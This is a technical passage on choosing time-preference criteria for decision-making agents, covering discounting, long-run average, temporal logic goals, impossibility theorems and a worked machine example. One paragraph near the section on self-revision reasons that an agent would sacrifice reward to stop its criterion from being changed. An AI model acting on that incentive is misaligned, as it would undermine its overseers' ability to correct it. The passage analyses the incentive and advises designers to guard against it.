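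An agent with a fixed lifetime does worse if it can't tell how much time is left. Suppose Sam is healthy and has ten weekends to live. The best plan switches to partying near the end and has an expected total of 68.7. The best of Sam's four stationary policies, partying when healthy and relaxing when sick, has an expected total of 67.2.

When an agent can't observe the whole state, it can do much worse without memory than with it. Suppose a robot carries parcels between two docks that look identical to it. From the west dock, "go east" earns 1 and takes it to the east dock. From the east dock, "go west" earns 1 and takes it back. The other action does nothing at either dock. A memoryless robot that always goes east earns at most one reward in total, so its long-run average reward per step is 0. If it tosses a coin at every step, it averages 0.5. A robot that remembers its last action and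 does the opposite averages 1, and loses at most one step if its first action is wrong.

In general, an agent that can't see the full state needs to track how likely each hidden state is, given everything it has observed. The number of possible combinations of these probabilities can be enormous even when a good policy is simple. In one of Pollock's examples, each of 300 buttons makes a robot arm try to remove a different block from a table. Each block removed earns $100 and each push costs $2. Half the blocks are likely to be greasy, and the arm removes a greasy block only 10% of the time it tries. The agent gets 300 pushes, and between them it can pay $1 to see which blocks are left. Pollock counts more than 10⁷⁴⁴ possible states of knowledge, yet the best plan is to push each button once and never look, for an expected profit of $15,900. An agent needs only a counter to follow this plan.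 A memoryless agent that never looks and doesn't randomise would push the same button 300 times and lose at least $500.

*On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* (Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge, 2003) studies agents in worlds where the effect of an action can depend on the entire past. Some of these agents are memoryless, some remember a fixed number of recent states and actions, and some, called "oblivious", use only the number of steps so far. In one example the agent can never perform the same action twice, yet a memoryless agent with four fixed rules reaches its goal. In other such worlds only an agent with memory succeeds.

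Memory makes an agent's program larger. With 1,000 states and 8 actions, a memoryless agent needs a table of 1,000 actions, or 3,000 bits. The tables of Laurence and colleagues grow as a power of the number of state-action pairs, so remembering the last two pairs could require 64 million entries. Searching for a memoryless agent can also be easier. If the world's responses are uncertain and depend on the past, deciding whether some agent is guaranteed to succeed is PSPACE-complete when the agent can remember everything. When the agent must be memoryless, the problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class that researchers believe to be easier. As far as anyone knows, both versions remain impractical for large problems.

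### Goals about the whole run

Some goals concern a whole run and have no obvious reward per step. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, can express many of them:

- "Always safe" is true of a run that never enters an unsafe state.
- "Eventually delivered" is true of a run in which the delivery happens at some step.
- "Always eventually charged" is true if, however long the run has lasted, the battery will be charged again. This means infinitely many charges.

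The agent's objective is to maximise the probability that the formula is true of its run. Maximising a discounted sum of rewards can lead to a different choice. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that reaches the goal in one step 90% of the time and otherwise destroys the robot, or a detour that always reaches the goal in 20 steps. For the formula "eventually reach the goal", the detour is better because it succeeds with probability 1 rather than 0.9. But with a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9, the shortcut has a value of 0.81 and the detour 0.12. The detour has the higher value only if γ is above about 0.9945, and a longer detour would need a higher γ.

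Repeated goals cause a similar mismatch. A guard robot receives a reward of 1 each time it visits a gate, discounted with γ = 0.9. It scores 6.5 if it visits at each of the first ten steps and never again, but 1.0 if it visits at the start and then every hundredth step forever. Only the second behaviour satisfies "always eventually at the gate".

"Eventually" allows any finite delay, so a delivery tomorrow and one in a million years satisfy the formula equally well. The agent therefore has no reason to hurry as long as delivery remains possible. A tester can never show that the agent has failed, because an undelivered parcel could still be delivered after any recording ends. A recording can show that an agent has violated "always safe", but it can never confirm that the agent won't.

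With an "always eventually" objective, no single action makes any difference. Arntzenius and colleagues describe Fred, who must say "0" or "1" at every step and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. What he says at any one step doesn't affect whether he wins, so he never has a reason to prefer "1" and could say "0" forever and lose. He needs a policy for the whole run, such as always saying "1". A designer can avoid the problem by adding deadlines, such as "always charge again within 100 steps".

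Temporal-logic goals can require memory even when the agent sees the full state. If a robot must keep visiting two rooms on either side of a corridor but has no memory and doesn't randomise, it always turns the same way and visits only one. It can alternate if it remembers the last room it visited. For any formula, a designer can build a finite automaton that tracks progress towards the goal during the run. Adding the automaton's state to the world's state gives a larger Markov decision process in which some stationary policy is optimal. The amount of memory is therefore fixed in advance, unlike the ever-growing counts needed for Tileworld, but in the worst case it grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

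### Whether an agent can learn them

A designer who doesn't know the probabilities would like a guarantee that the agent will probably have a nearly optimal policy after some number of trials. That number should depend only on the size of the world and the accuracy and confidence required. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in 2021 that such a guarantee is possible for formulas that can always be decided within a fixed number of steps, such as "delivered within 10 steps", but not for any others, including plain "eventually" and "always".

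In a small example of the difficulty, an agent has two buttons, and each press almost always does nothing. With a small probability p per press, the right button takes the agent to the goal and the wrong one takes it to a trap it can't leave. An agent that always presses the right button reaches the goal with probability 1, while one that always presses the wrong button never reaches it. If p is one in a billion, a million presses have only a 0.1% chance of revealing which button is which. No number of trials that the designer fixes in advance is enough for every p. With p still at one in a billion, γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, choosing the wrong button lowers the expected discounted return by only about 0.0000001, so a discounting agent can ignore the mistake.

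Alur and colleagues showed in the same year that the guarantee is impossible even for goals of the form "always avoid". They also proved that some kinds of translation from temporal logic into rewards can't preserve the optimal policies in every world if they are made without knowing the probabilities. The shortcut example suggests why, since a discount factor high enough for one detour is too low for a longer one.

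Later work avoids these results by adding assumptions or weakening the requirements. Voloshin and colleagues (2022) assume that the designer knows a lower limit on every nonzero probability, which rules out an arbitrarily small p. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) let the number of trials depend on how quickly a good policy makes progress towards the goal. Another approach discounts inside the logic, so that a late delivery satisfies "eventually" to a lesser degree. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) also proved that an agent can learn any objective that is continuous in the sense that guarantees a best policy, provided a program can compute how many steps are needed for any required accuracy.

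## Why no criterion is agreed on, and why the designer must choose

Every criterion so far fails on some example. Economists have searched since the 1960s for one that doesn't, mostly to compare futures in which each generation has some level of utility. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, points out that the mathematics is the same for a single agent that doesn't care what order its rewards arrive in. Many of the results are proofs that no ranking can combine certain reasonable properties.

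### Five properties and the criteria that lack them

Any ranking of reward streams should be transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Economists have also asked for these properties, some of which appeared among Jonsson's conditions:

- *Completeness*: of any two streams, one is better or they are equally good.
- *More is better*: a stream that is higher at some step and lower at none is better.
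- *Equal treatment*: swapping the rewards of two steps makes a stream neither better nor worse.
- *Continuity*: if one stream is strictly better than another, small enough changes to the rewards can't reverse the order, even if they affect every step.
- *Common first step*: putting the same reward in front of both streams doesn't change their order.

The table applies the criteria to all streams whose rewards have a limit on their size.

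| Criterion | Complete | More is better | Equal treatment | Continuous | Common first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next reward only | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Final state, taken as a limit | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Sum of the next h rewards | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Discounted sum | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Long-run average (lower limit) | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Overtaking, average overtaking | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
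| Blackwell optimality | no | yes | no | no | yes |

With a horizon of two steps, the stream 0, 3, 0, … has a higher total than 2, 0, 0, … (3 against 2). Adding a 0 to the front of both pushes the 3 outside the horizon, so the second stream has the higher total (2 against 0). This reversal is the defect that makes a receding-horizon agent drop its plans.

Overtaking isn't continuous because a single reward of 1 followed by zeros beats a stream of zeros, but loses to a stream that gives 0.001 at every step. The same is true for any other positive amount, however small.

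Blackwell optimality does not quite treat all times equally. Zame lists it, as the "patient limit", among the rankings that do, but it still ranks a stream higher if the same reward comes sooner.

### How Koopmans derived discounting

The discounted sum lacks only equal treatment, and in 1960 Tjalling Koopmans showed in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* that this is no accident. The simplest version of his result starts with a complete and continuous ranking in which more is better. It adds an independence condition, under which the trade-off between the rewards of some steps never depends on the rewards of the others. Such a ranking adds up a value for each step,

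u₀(r₀) + u₁(r₁) + u₂(r₂) + …,

where each step may so far have its own function u.

Now add the common first step. If both streams begin with the same reward, the first term cancels, and the functions u₁, u₂, … have to rank the rest exactly as u₀, u₁, … would have ranked it from the start. They can do so only if each function is the one before it multiplied by the same positive constant β. The sum becomes

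u(r₀) + βu(r₁) + β²u(r₂) + ….

Continuity then requires β to be below 1. Otherwise a tiny improvement at every step would add up to an infinite gain, which could outweigh any early loss, as it does under overtaking. Koopmans also considered a weaker independence condition. It doesn't give a discounted sum, but it still implies impatience over at least part of the range of rewards.

A designer who accepts all these conditions has to discount, but can choose any β between 0 and 1 and any u that rises with the reward.

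*Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* describes Koopmans's conditions as "seemingly compelling" but objects that discounting leads to outcomes that are hard to justify. It keeps his general framework and adds a weak condition of fairness to the future. Suppose the present has 10 and everybody later has 1. If the present gives up 5 so that everybody later has 2, the present is still the best off, and the condition requires the new stream to be at least as good as the old one. Discounting with γ = 0.8 violates this condition, because the old stream is worth 14 and the new one 13. With a high enough γ, the new stream is worth more, but discounting still violates the condition for other changes in which the later gain is smaller.

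### Equal treatment rules out a numerical score

The designer may instead insist on equal treatment. In 1965, Peter Diamond showed that no complete, transitive ranking can combine equal treatment with "more is better" and continuity. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity and showed that, for any ranking that meets the other two conditions, no real-valued function U always gives better streams higher numbers.

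Their result has a short proof that needs only rewards of 0 and 1. Suppose such a U exists.

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, such as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, …. For any number x between 0 and 1, let the stream A(x) pay 1 at step n if the nth fraction on the list is below x, and 0 otherwise. For example, A(0.5) begins 0, 1, 0, 1, 0.
2. Let B(x) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to a 1. More is better, so U(B(x)) is higher than U(A(x)).
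3. Take any y larger than x. Infinitely many fractions lie between x and y, so A(y) pays 1 at infinitely many steps where A(x) pays 0, and it never pays less than A(x). B(x) has only one extra 1. If A(y) also pays 1 at that step, A(y) is ahead of B(x) at infinitely many steps and behind at none. If A(y) pays 0 there, swap B(x)'s extra 1 with one of its 0s at a step where A(y) pays 1. The swap doesn't change B(x)'s score, and afterwards A(y) is again ahead at infinitely many steps and behind at none. Either way, U(A(y)) is higher than U(B(x)).
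4. So every x has its own gap on the number line, from U(A(x)) to U(B(x)), and the gaps for different x never overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, which gives every x a fraction of its own. But Cantor proved that there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so U can't exist.

Diamond's theorem follows. Take any stream with rewards between 0 and 1 and compare it with a steady stream c, c, c, …. At c = 0 the steady stream is no better, and at c = 1 it is no worse. If the ranking is complete and continuous, the steady stream can't jump from worse to better as c rises, so at some c the two streams are equally good. Because more is better, there is only one such c, and it could serve as the stream's score. The proof above rules out any such score, so the ranking can't be both complete and continuous.

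*On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) extends the result to overtaking, even though overtaking leaves some pairs of streams unranked. No scoring function can always give a higher score to the stream that overtakes the other. The streams in the proof also show this, since B(x) overtakes A(x), and A(y) overtakes B(x) whenever y is larger than x.

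Reinforcement learning depends heavily on numerical values, so these results matter for an agent that must compare arbitrary streams. They matter less in a finite Markov decision process, where an agent can compare its finitely many stationary policies by gain and then by bias, without combining the two into one number.

### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

A designer could give up the score and still want a complete ranking with equal treatment in which more is better. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that such rankings exist. As Zame explains, the proof starts with the pairs whose order the two conditions determine. One stream ranks above another if, after rearranging finitely many of its rewards, it is higher at some step and lower at none. This leaves most pairs undecided. A general theorem of set theory then guarantees that some complete ranking agrees with all the pairs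 already ordered. The theorem doesn't produce that ranking, because it relies on the *axiom of choice*, which asserts that one can make infinitely many selections at once without a rule for making them.

Zame proves that this is unavoidable. He considers two streams whose rewards are drawn independently at random from between 0 and 1. Suppose the ranking is measurable, meaning that "the first stream is better" has a well-defined probability. Equal treatment means that rearranging finitely many rewards never changes the ranking, so by a standard theorem, the Hewitt–Savage law, this probability is 0 or 1. By symmetry, "the second stream is better" has the same probability, and both can't be 1, so both are 0. Two random streams are therefore equally good with probability 1, and some fixed stream X ties with almost every random stream.

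With probability 2/3, a random stream has a first reward of at most 8/9, a second of at most 15/16, a third of at most 24/25, and so on. If we raise every reward in each of these streams by half the distance between its limit and 1, the raised streams also have a total probability of 2/3. Each raised stream is better than its original, and almost every original ties with X, so almost every raised stream is better than X. No stream can both tie with X and be better than X, yet the probabilities of these two groups add up to at least 4/3. This is impossible, so the ranking can't be measurable.

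Sets defined using the sums, limits and comparisons of ordinary analysis are measurable. In 1970 Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. The model keeps a weaker axiom of choice that is strong enough for nearly all of formal economics and classical analysis. Zame concludes that the weaker axioms can't prove that a ranking of the required kind exists, and that no explicit description can pick one out. Luc Lauwers used infinite Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics, to reach a similar conclusion for a restricted set of streams, in work circulated in 2006 and published in 2010.

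Zame claims in the first theorem of *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that for every ranking with equal treatment, measurable or not, almost all pairs are tied or unranked. Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample in a correction to the paper, but find that the other results, which form its core, still hold. The argument above uses the claim only for measurable rankings, where it is true.

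The familiar criteria behave as expected from the argument. Two random streams both average 0.5, so the long-run average ranks them equally. The difference between their running totals keeps crossing zero, so neither stays ahead for good. The discounted sum can rank them because it doesn't treat all times equally.

This limit applies to ranking all streams, but most agents face only some of them. Jonsson's theorems show that average overtaking ranks every pair of streams that stationary policies produce in a finite Markov decision process. The limit matters if the world keeps changing without settling into a pattern, or if the agent's behaviour depends on an ever longer past.

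### Axioms for an agent that faces chance

The economists' theorems start from fixed streams. Other researchers start from an agent's preferences between gambles and ask when rewards can represent them. They build on the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Preferences must be complete and transitive. If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. Mixing the same third option into two gambles, with the same probability, must not change which the agent prefers. An agent whose preferences meet these axioms acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

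Here an outcome is a whole run, so the axioms alone allow any run to have any utility. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add *memorylessness*, under which the steps already taken don't affect the agent's preferences between gambles over what comes next. This has a strong consequence. Let t be one step, and compare the utility of a future F with the utility of t followed by F. Both utilities rank all futures in the same way, and two utility functions of this kind that agree on every gamble can differ only by a positive multiple and a constant. So

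u(t, then F) = r(t) + m(t) u(F).

The constant r(t) is the step's reward, and the multiple m(t) acts as its discount factor. Silviu Pitis had reached the same form in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), using two extra axioms and another assumption in place of one axiom.

The multiplier need not be the same at every step. In the discussion of stopping chances, the cleaning robot had m = 0.98 near the stairs and 0.999 elsewhere. The axioms don't require m to be below 1. If someone has preferences between all gambles, those preferences determine m, and r up to a choice of unit. A designer who doesn't know what they prefer can't use the theorem to work out either number.

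To remove the multipliers, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a stronger axiom, *additivity*. One consequence is that if part of a run is fixed, an agent can ignore that part and improve the remaining parts independently. Under this axiom, every m(t) is 1, and the utility of a run is the plain sum of its rewards. This works for the finite runs in the theorem, but on an endless run it brings back the infinite totals that made the designer look for a criterion.

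Michael Bowling and colleagues took up the same question in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis (2022)*. The hypothesis of the title is that maximising expected cumulative reward can express every goal. As Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, report, a reward that depends only on the current situation can express a set of preferences exactly when they satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, "γ-temporal indifference". For γ = 1/2, the fifth axiom requires indifference between these gambles:

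- with probability 2/3, take step t and then follow future A; otherwise follow B at once;
- with probability 2/3, take step t and then follow future B; otherwise follow A at once.

In both gambles, the future after t has a probability of 2/3 and a discount factor of 1/2, so its weight is 1/3, the same as that of the future that starts at once. For a different discount factor γ, the probability is 1/(1 + γ). The designer therefore has to choose γ to state the axiom, and the theorem gives back the same value.

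Abel and colleagues advise designers to check whether their goals satisfy the axioms. Completeness requires an exchange rate between any two experiences, such as a walk on the beach and a breakfast, and some philosophers deny that happiness and justice have one. The axiom about mixing in a third option rules out some common attitudes to risk. Abel and colleagues don't reject rewards, but they want researchers to also consider other ways of stating a goal, including constraints and logical formulas.

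### Hutter's survey of horizons

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent meant to work in any environment that a computer could simulate. It has unlimited computing power, considers every such environment consistent with its experience, and gives simpler ones more weight. The aim is a general theory of intelligence with nothing left to tune. But *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) calls the choice of horizon the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model, and its survey of the options ends without a firm answer.

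Hutter considers a fixed lifetime correct if it is known, but it usually isn't, often because people keep a machine running for longer if it works well. Geometric discounting needs no end date, but it introduces an arbitrary time scale, 1/(1 − γ), and letting γ approach 1 brings back the problems of an infinite horizon. A horizon proportional to the agent's age avoids a fixed time scale. Hutter thinks this may be enough in practice, but he is uncomfortable with building in such a limit from the start.

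The discount he favours gives step k the weight 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints k. With these weights the agent's effective horizon grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. A designer who wants a less patient agent can make later rewards smaller. Oddly, step 1,000,000 counts for more than most of its neighbours, because a million has a much shorter description than most numbers near it. K also depends on the programming language, which somebody has to choose, and no program can calculate K for every number.

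Another option is an infinite horizon. If the agent has finitely many actions, at least one of them is best for infinitely many horizons, and Hutter lets the agent take such an action. In the three-path example, the agent takes the 11-path, which is best for every horizon above 16. The rule needs no parameter and always yields an action.

An infinite horizon can also give a terrible plan. Suppose that k days of uninterrupted work earn k² days of holiday, and only holidays are worth anything. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four days of rest would give only about 73 days of holiday. With a lifetime of 10,100 days, the best plan is to work for 100 days and rest for 10,000. The longer the lifetime, the later the holiday starts, so an agent with an infinite horizon never takes a holiday.

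Hutter also rejects the long-run average because it ignores whatever the agent does in its first k steps. He rejects bias as a criterion because it may not converge in general environments.

Hutter was unsure how much the choice of horizon matters. He thought that any large and simple horizon might do, such as 2^65,536 steps, but also that the horizon might turn out to be a central problem for all planning. He conjectured that the infinite horizon works in environments where distant events are only loosely connected, but he had no proof.

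### Three claims to have the right answer

Some people think one of the criteria is simply correct. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that favouring earlier generations comes "merely from the weakness of the imagination". Henry Sidgwick had already written that the time at which someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness. Ramsey kept his totals finite without a discount factor by assuming a highest attainable level of well-being and judging a plan by its total shortfall from that level. This resembles bias, which also adds up differences from a fixed level.

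The argument for equal treatment is strong when the rewards stand for people's welfare. A flood doesn't hurt people less because it happens in fifty years. The argument is weaker when the rewards are money that the owner can invest, since waiting then means losing returns. Equal treatment can also require large sacrifices now, because over an endless future any permanent improvement, however small, eventually outweighs any finite sacrifice. Ramsey's principle gives the designer a reason to reject pure impatience, but theorems by Diamond and by Basu and Mitra show that the principle alone doesn't produce a usable ranking.

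Supporters of the long-run average, such as Naik and colleagues, make the narrower claim that a discount factor added only for convenience does not belong in the goal of a task that really continues. Meinert and colleagues also describe the average as an alternative for such tasks, but conclude that no temporal criterion is neutral, because each one gives some consequences less weight. Their conclusion is fair, though the average remains a good default for recurrent worlds.

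The third position is that the problem is artificial. Hutter remarks that a real lifetime is always finite, even if it is large. A designer could therefore maximise the expected total reward over the machine's actual life, weighting each step by the chance that the machine is still running. The designer would estimate these weights as an engineering problem rather than choose them by taste. This is the most convincing of the three answers for a machine whose rewards all stop when it does.

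Estimating the machine's lifetime still leaves some choices open. The cleaning robot has a higher expected total reward away from the stairs but a higher reward per step of its life beside them, so the designer has to choose between total and average even though both lives are finite. The expected total can also be infinite despite the estimate. For example, if the designer considers every survival rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, the expected lifetime is infinite. The consequences of what a machine does can also outlast the machine, as the dam example showed.

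### Why the agent can't make the first choice

If no theorem determines the criterion, even a very capable agent can't choose one for itself without already having one. Choosing a criterion is an action whose consequences are spread over time, and the agent needs a criterion to weigh those consequences and judge which choice is best.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can switch to another criterion before choosing among the three paths. If it keeps its own, it will take the 10-path, which it values at 59.0. If it switches to the long-run average, it will take the 11-path, which it now values at 58.5, and if it switches to a five-step horizon, it will take the 2-path, which it now values at 16.2. So it keeps γ = 0.9. By the same reasoning, an agent that maximises the average keeps the average, and one with a five-step horizon keeps its horizon. All three agents reason correctly, but each judges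 the alternatives by its own criterion, so their choices don't show which criterion is right.

However, an agent that is not time consistent can find fault with its own criterion by examining it. The person who plans to wait for the $110, but expects to take the $100 when the time comes, has a reason to commit to waiting. Hutter's agent with the two-step horizon would, at step 1, prefer a successor that collects at step 2. So an agent can discover that it would do better to fix its weights once and keep them. But it judges this by its current weights, which somebody else chose.

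The designer can make the choice of criterion irrelevant by rewarding the agent for following a particular policy, but this requires already knowing what the agent should do in every state, which the criterion was supposed to determine. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that if the policy is memoryless, the designer can give a reward of 1 for each action that matches it and −1 for any other. The agent then follows the policy whether it maximises the next reward, a discounted sum or the long-run average.

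The argument also doesn't mean that the designer has to type in a number. There are at least three ways to avoid doing so.

The first is to learn the criterion from people. A program can observe somebody's choices and search for rewards and a discount factor that would explain them. Researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*. But several explanations often fit the same choices. Suppose Sam always relaxes. This is optimal with γ = 0.99 if partying when healthy is worth 10, as in the original table, but also with γ = 0.8 if partying when healthy is worth 9. Watching Sam for longer in the same situation won't show which explanation is right, although changing the rewards or the risks might.

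The designer also has to specify what kind of criterion the program should look for. No constant discount factor fits the person who changes their mind about the $100, so somebody has to decide whether to treat the change of mind as a mistake to correct or a preference to respect. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that a reward function may describe a person badly unless the person's preferences satisfy additivity. Learning from people can still be an improvement, since people often find it easier to choose between examples than to state a discount factor. But the designer still has to choose whose decisions count, which criteria the program considers, and how it handles inconsistent decisions.

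The second way is to let a program tune the discount factor. Some methods adjust it during training, and others, such as *AdaGamma (2026)*, let it vary with the state. Tuning requires a score for comparing settings. Suppose the score in the three-path example is the total reward over a trial. With trials of five steps, the program will settle on a γ below 0.585, which leads to the 2-path. With ten steps, it will choose a γ between 0.585 and 0.909, and with a thousand, a higher one. So the designer has chosen a fixed horizon by choosing the length of the trial. Meinert and colleagues add that tuning over complete lifetimes can give an agent information that it wouldn't have if it lived only once.

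The third possibility is an agent that revises its own trade-offs as it goes. Meinert and colleagues propose ten desirable properties for agents that learn throughout an endless life, and the ninth, D9, is close to this. Under D9, an agent should weigh delays, competing objectives and rare disasters, and adjust how it weighs them as conditions and priorities change. D9 prescribes no criterion for doing so. The test is whether the agent can make the *intended* trade-offs over time without overlooking important late consequences, but D9 doesn't specify who decides which trade-offs are intended.

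Meinert and colleagues review existing methods that answer part of that question. A method by Deschamps and colleagues adapts an agent to preferences that change over time and needn't be a simple weighted sum, but people still supply the current preferences from outside. CORe3 lets an agent take on new objectives and keep pursuing old ones after their reward signals disappear. It also receives its preferences from outside, and it combines the objectives with fixed weights. Meinert and colleagues found no evaluation of a single agent that maintains and revises its trade-offs across time, objectives and risk throughout one continuing life.

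Such an agent might be possible, but it would need a rule for when and how to revise. Often the revisions will only reflect new facts. If a machine learns that its motor is wearing out and lowers γ to match the higher chance of failure, it is still maximising its expected total reward, which is the goal the designer chose. Other revisions would change the goal itself, but the designer would still have chosen the rule for making them.

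An agent may also have a reason to prevent this second kind of revision. If someone switches the agent with γ = 0.9 to the average before it chooses a path, it loses 0.59 by its original criterion, so it would give up almost that much reward to stop the switch. A designer who wants to be able to change the criterion later has to plan for this from the start, for example by making sure the agent can't interfere with the change.

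## Choosing a criterion for a particular agent and testing the choice

No theorem determines the right criterion, so a designer has to choose one based on facts about the agent, such as how long it will run, what it can break and who is harmed by delays. Considering these in order helps, since the answer to an early question often settles later ones.

1. *Does the task end?* If it ends on a known date, the agent should maximise its total reward up to that date, and it needs to know how much time is left. If it is sure to end but nobody knows when, the expected total still works. If only the result matters, the designer can score the last state. The remaining questions are mainly for tasks that don't end.
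2. *Can the agent undo its mistakes?* If it can always get back to the states it has left, the long-run average is a good default. If it can break something for good, the designer should put that risk in the transition probabilities, not in a discount factor. If every policy leads to permanent failure sooner or later, the averages all tie, and the total reward before failure is a better measure.
3. *Is delay itself a cost?* It is if the owner could invest the rewards, or if something outside the agent's control might stop the machine. The interest rate or the chance of stopping then determines γ. Otherwise there is little reason to put a discount factor in the goal, unless the designer simply wants good things sooner.
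4. *Do early gains and losses matter?* The average ignores them. A designer who would mind an agent that wasted its first year should use bias to break ties. Few will need to go on to Blackwell optimality.
5. *Must some outcome never happen, whatever its timing?* Then the designer should take that outcome out of the sum and make it a constraint, such as a limit on its probability per year.
6. *Can a program compute the criterion?* In a small world with known probabilities, it can compute any criterion that the earlier answers are likely to suggest. In a large or unknown world, the discounted sum is usually the easiest. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) notes that some learning algorithms guarantee a nearly optimal discounted sum with high probability. A designer who wants something else can still use discounting as a tool for the search.

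### One machine under every criterion

Suppose a machine chooses at every step whether to run fast or carefully. Running fast earns 10 per step, but each step has a 1% chance of permanent failure, after which the machine earns nothing. Running carefully earns 9 per step with no risk.

One fast step earns 1 more than a careful step but carries a 1% chance of losing everything the machine would have earned afterwards. Running fast is therefore better if those later earnings are worth less than 100, and worse if they are worth more. The best speed differs between criteria because the same later earnings are worth different amounts under them.

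An agent that maximises the next reward gives the future no value, so it runs fast. With a horizon, the value of the future depends on how many steps remain. A working machine's maximum expected earnings are 95.6 over ten steps and 104.7 over eleven. An agent that plans 11 steps ahead has ten steps left after the current one, so it runs fast, while an agent that plans 12 steps ahead has eleven left and runs carefully.

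A receding-horizon agent with a horizon of 11 runs the machine fast every time, breaks it after 100 steps on average, and earns an expected total of 1,000. With a horizon just one step longer, it earns 9 per step forever.

With a fixed lifetime of 1,000 steps, the best plan is to run carefully for 989 steps and fast for the last 11. Running fast at the end adds only 5.7 to an expected total of about 9,000, and it leaves a 10% chance that the machine is broken at the end. If the owner could sell a working machine for more than 100, running fast would not be worthwhile, and the designer should add the sale price as a terminal value.

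For a discounting agent, a careful future is worth 9γ/(1 − γ), which equals 100 when γ = 100/109, or about 0.917. The agent runs fast when γ is below 100/109 and carefully when γ is above it.

| Criterion | Fast | Careful | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next reward | 10 | 9 | fast |
| Chance that the machine works at the next step | 0.99 | 1 | careful |
| Chance that it still works in the distant future | 0 | 1 | careful |
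| Receding horizon, 11 steps | 104.66 | 104.62 | fast |
| Receding horizon, 12 steps | 113.62 | 113.66 | careful |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 91.7 | 90 | fast |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | 502.5 | 900 | careful |
| Long-run average | 0 | 9 | careful |

The two horizon rows compare only the first step, on the assumption that the agent acts as well as it can in the remaining steps. The other reward rows compare policies of running at one speed forever.

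Running carefully is also Blackwell optimal, because it is optimal for every γ above 100/109. It is also better under the overtaking criterion, because its expected total stays ahead from step 23 onward. A designer who compared only the biases, without checking that the averages tie, would choose the wrong speed, because running fast has a bias of 1,000 and running carefully has a bias of 0.

For this machine, the questions lead to the same answer as the average. The task has no planned end and the failure is permanent. Delay could still justify running fast, but only if it greatly reduced the value of later rewards. A discount factor of 100/109 corresponds to interest of 9% per step, so at 5% a year a step would have to last about 21 months before running fast made sense. If γ is the chance of surviving, at each step, causes that the agent can't influence, the threshold corresponds to an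 average life of about 12 steps, so running fast is reasonable for a machine that somebody will probably scrap within that time anyway.

A constraint can make this arithmetic unnecessary. If the owner allows at most a 1% chance of failure over the machine's whole life, a single fast step uses up that allowance.

As with the cleaning robot, the long-run average works here only because one option is perfectly safe. If running carefully had even a one-in-a-million chance of failure per step, the designer should instead compare the expected totals, which would be 9,000,000 for running carefully and 1,000 for running fast.

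The designer also has to be careful about what the program treats as the end of a run. Knox points out in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that adding the same amount to every reward never changes the best policy when all runs from a given state have the same length, as they do in endless tasks, but can change it when there are goal or failure states. Suppose the designer subtracts 10 from every reward, so that running fast earns 0 and running carefully earns −1. If the program also gives −10 for every step that the machine spends broken, the best policy stays the same. But if the program ends the run at failure, those steps no longer count against running fast, which is then better at every discount factor.

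### When the machine can be repaired

Now suppose that a failure costs R steps of repair, during which the machine earns nothing, and that it then works as before. A machine that always runs fast works for 100 steps on average between repairs and earns 1,000 in that time, so its long-run average is

1000 / (100 + R).

This is more than 9 when R is below about 11.1. With a repair time of 11 steps the average is 9.01, and with 12 steps it is 8.93. The threshold follows from the rule for permanent failure. A repair loses the earnings of R careful steps, or 9R, and a 1% chance of losing 9R is worth taking for an extra 1 as long as 9R is below 100. If the repair also has a bill, the designer should add it to the 9R. A five-step repair with a bill of 60 loses 105 in total, which is more than 100, so the machine should run carefully.

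If the repair takes 11 steps or fewer and has no bill, a discounting agent runs fast whatever its discount factor, since discounting can only make the lost steps count for less. If the repair takes 20 steps, the agent runs fast when γ is below about 0.94 and carefully when γ is higher. The choice of criterion therefore matters much less when mistakes are easy to repair, and a designer who can shorten the repair to 11 steps doesn't have to decide whether, or how much, the agent should discount.

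### Finding where the behaviour changes

A designer should test the finished agent too, because it might not maximise what the designer intended. One test is to retrain the agent, or solve its decision problem again, with different horizons or discount factors and note where its behaviour changes.

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) describes a form of this test. It uses a binary search to find the lowest discount factor at which a set of rewards still leads to the wanted policy. The paper's aim is to design rewards that an agent can learn from quickly, and a low value turned out to be a good sign of fast learning. For the machine that can't be repaired, the search tries 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, which all lead to running fast, then 0.9375, which leads to running carefully. After eight tries, the threshold is known to lie between 0.914 and 0.918. A binary search assumes that the behaviour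 changes only once. In other worlds it can change back and forth as γ rises, so it is safer to try evenly spaced values first and then search around each change.

If the planned setting is close to a value at which the best policy changes, the agent's behaviour depends on details that nobody knows well. For example, with γ = 0.92, the machine should run carefully if the risk of a fast step is 1%, but fast if the risk is 0.95%.

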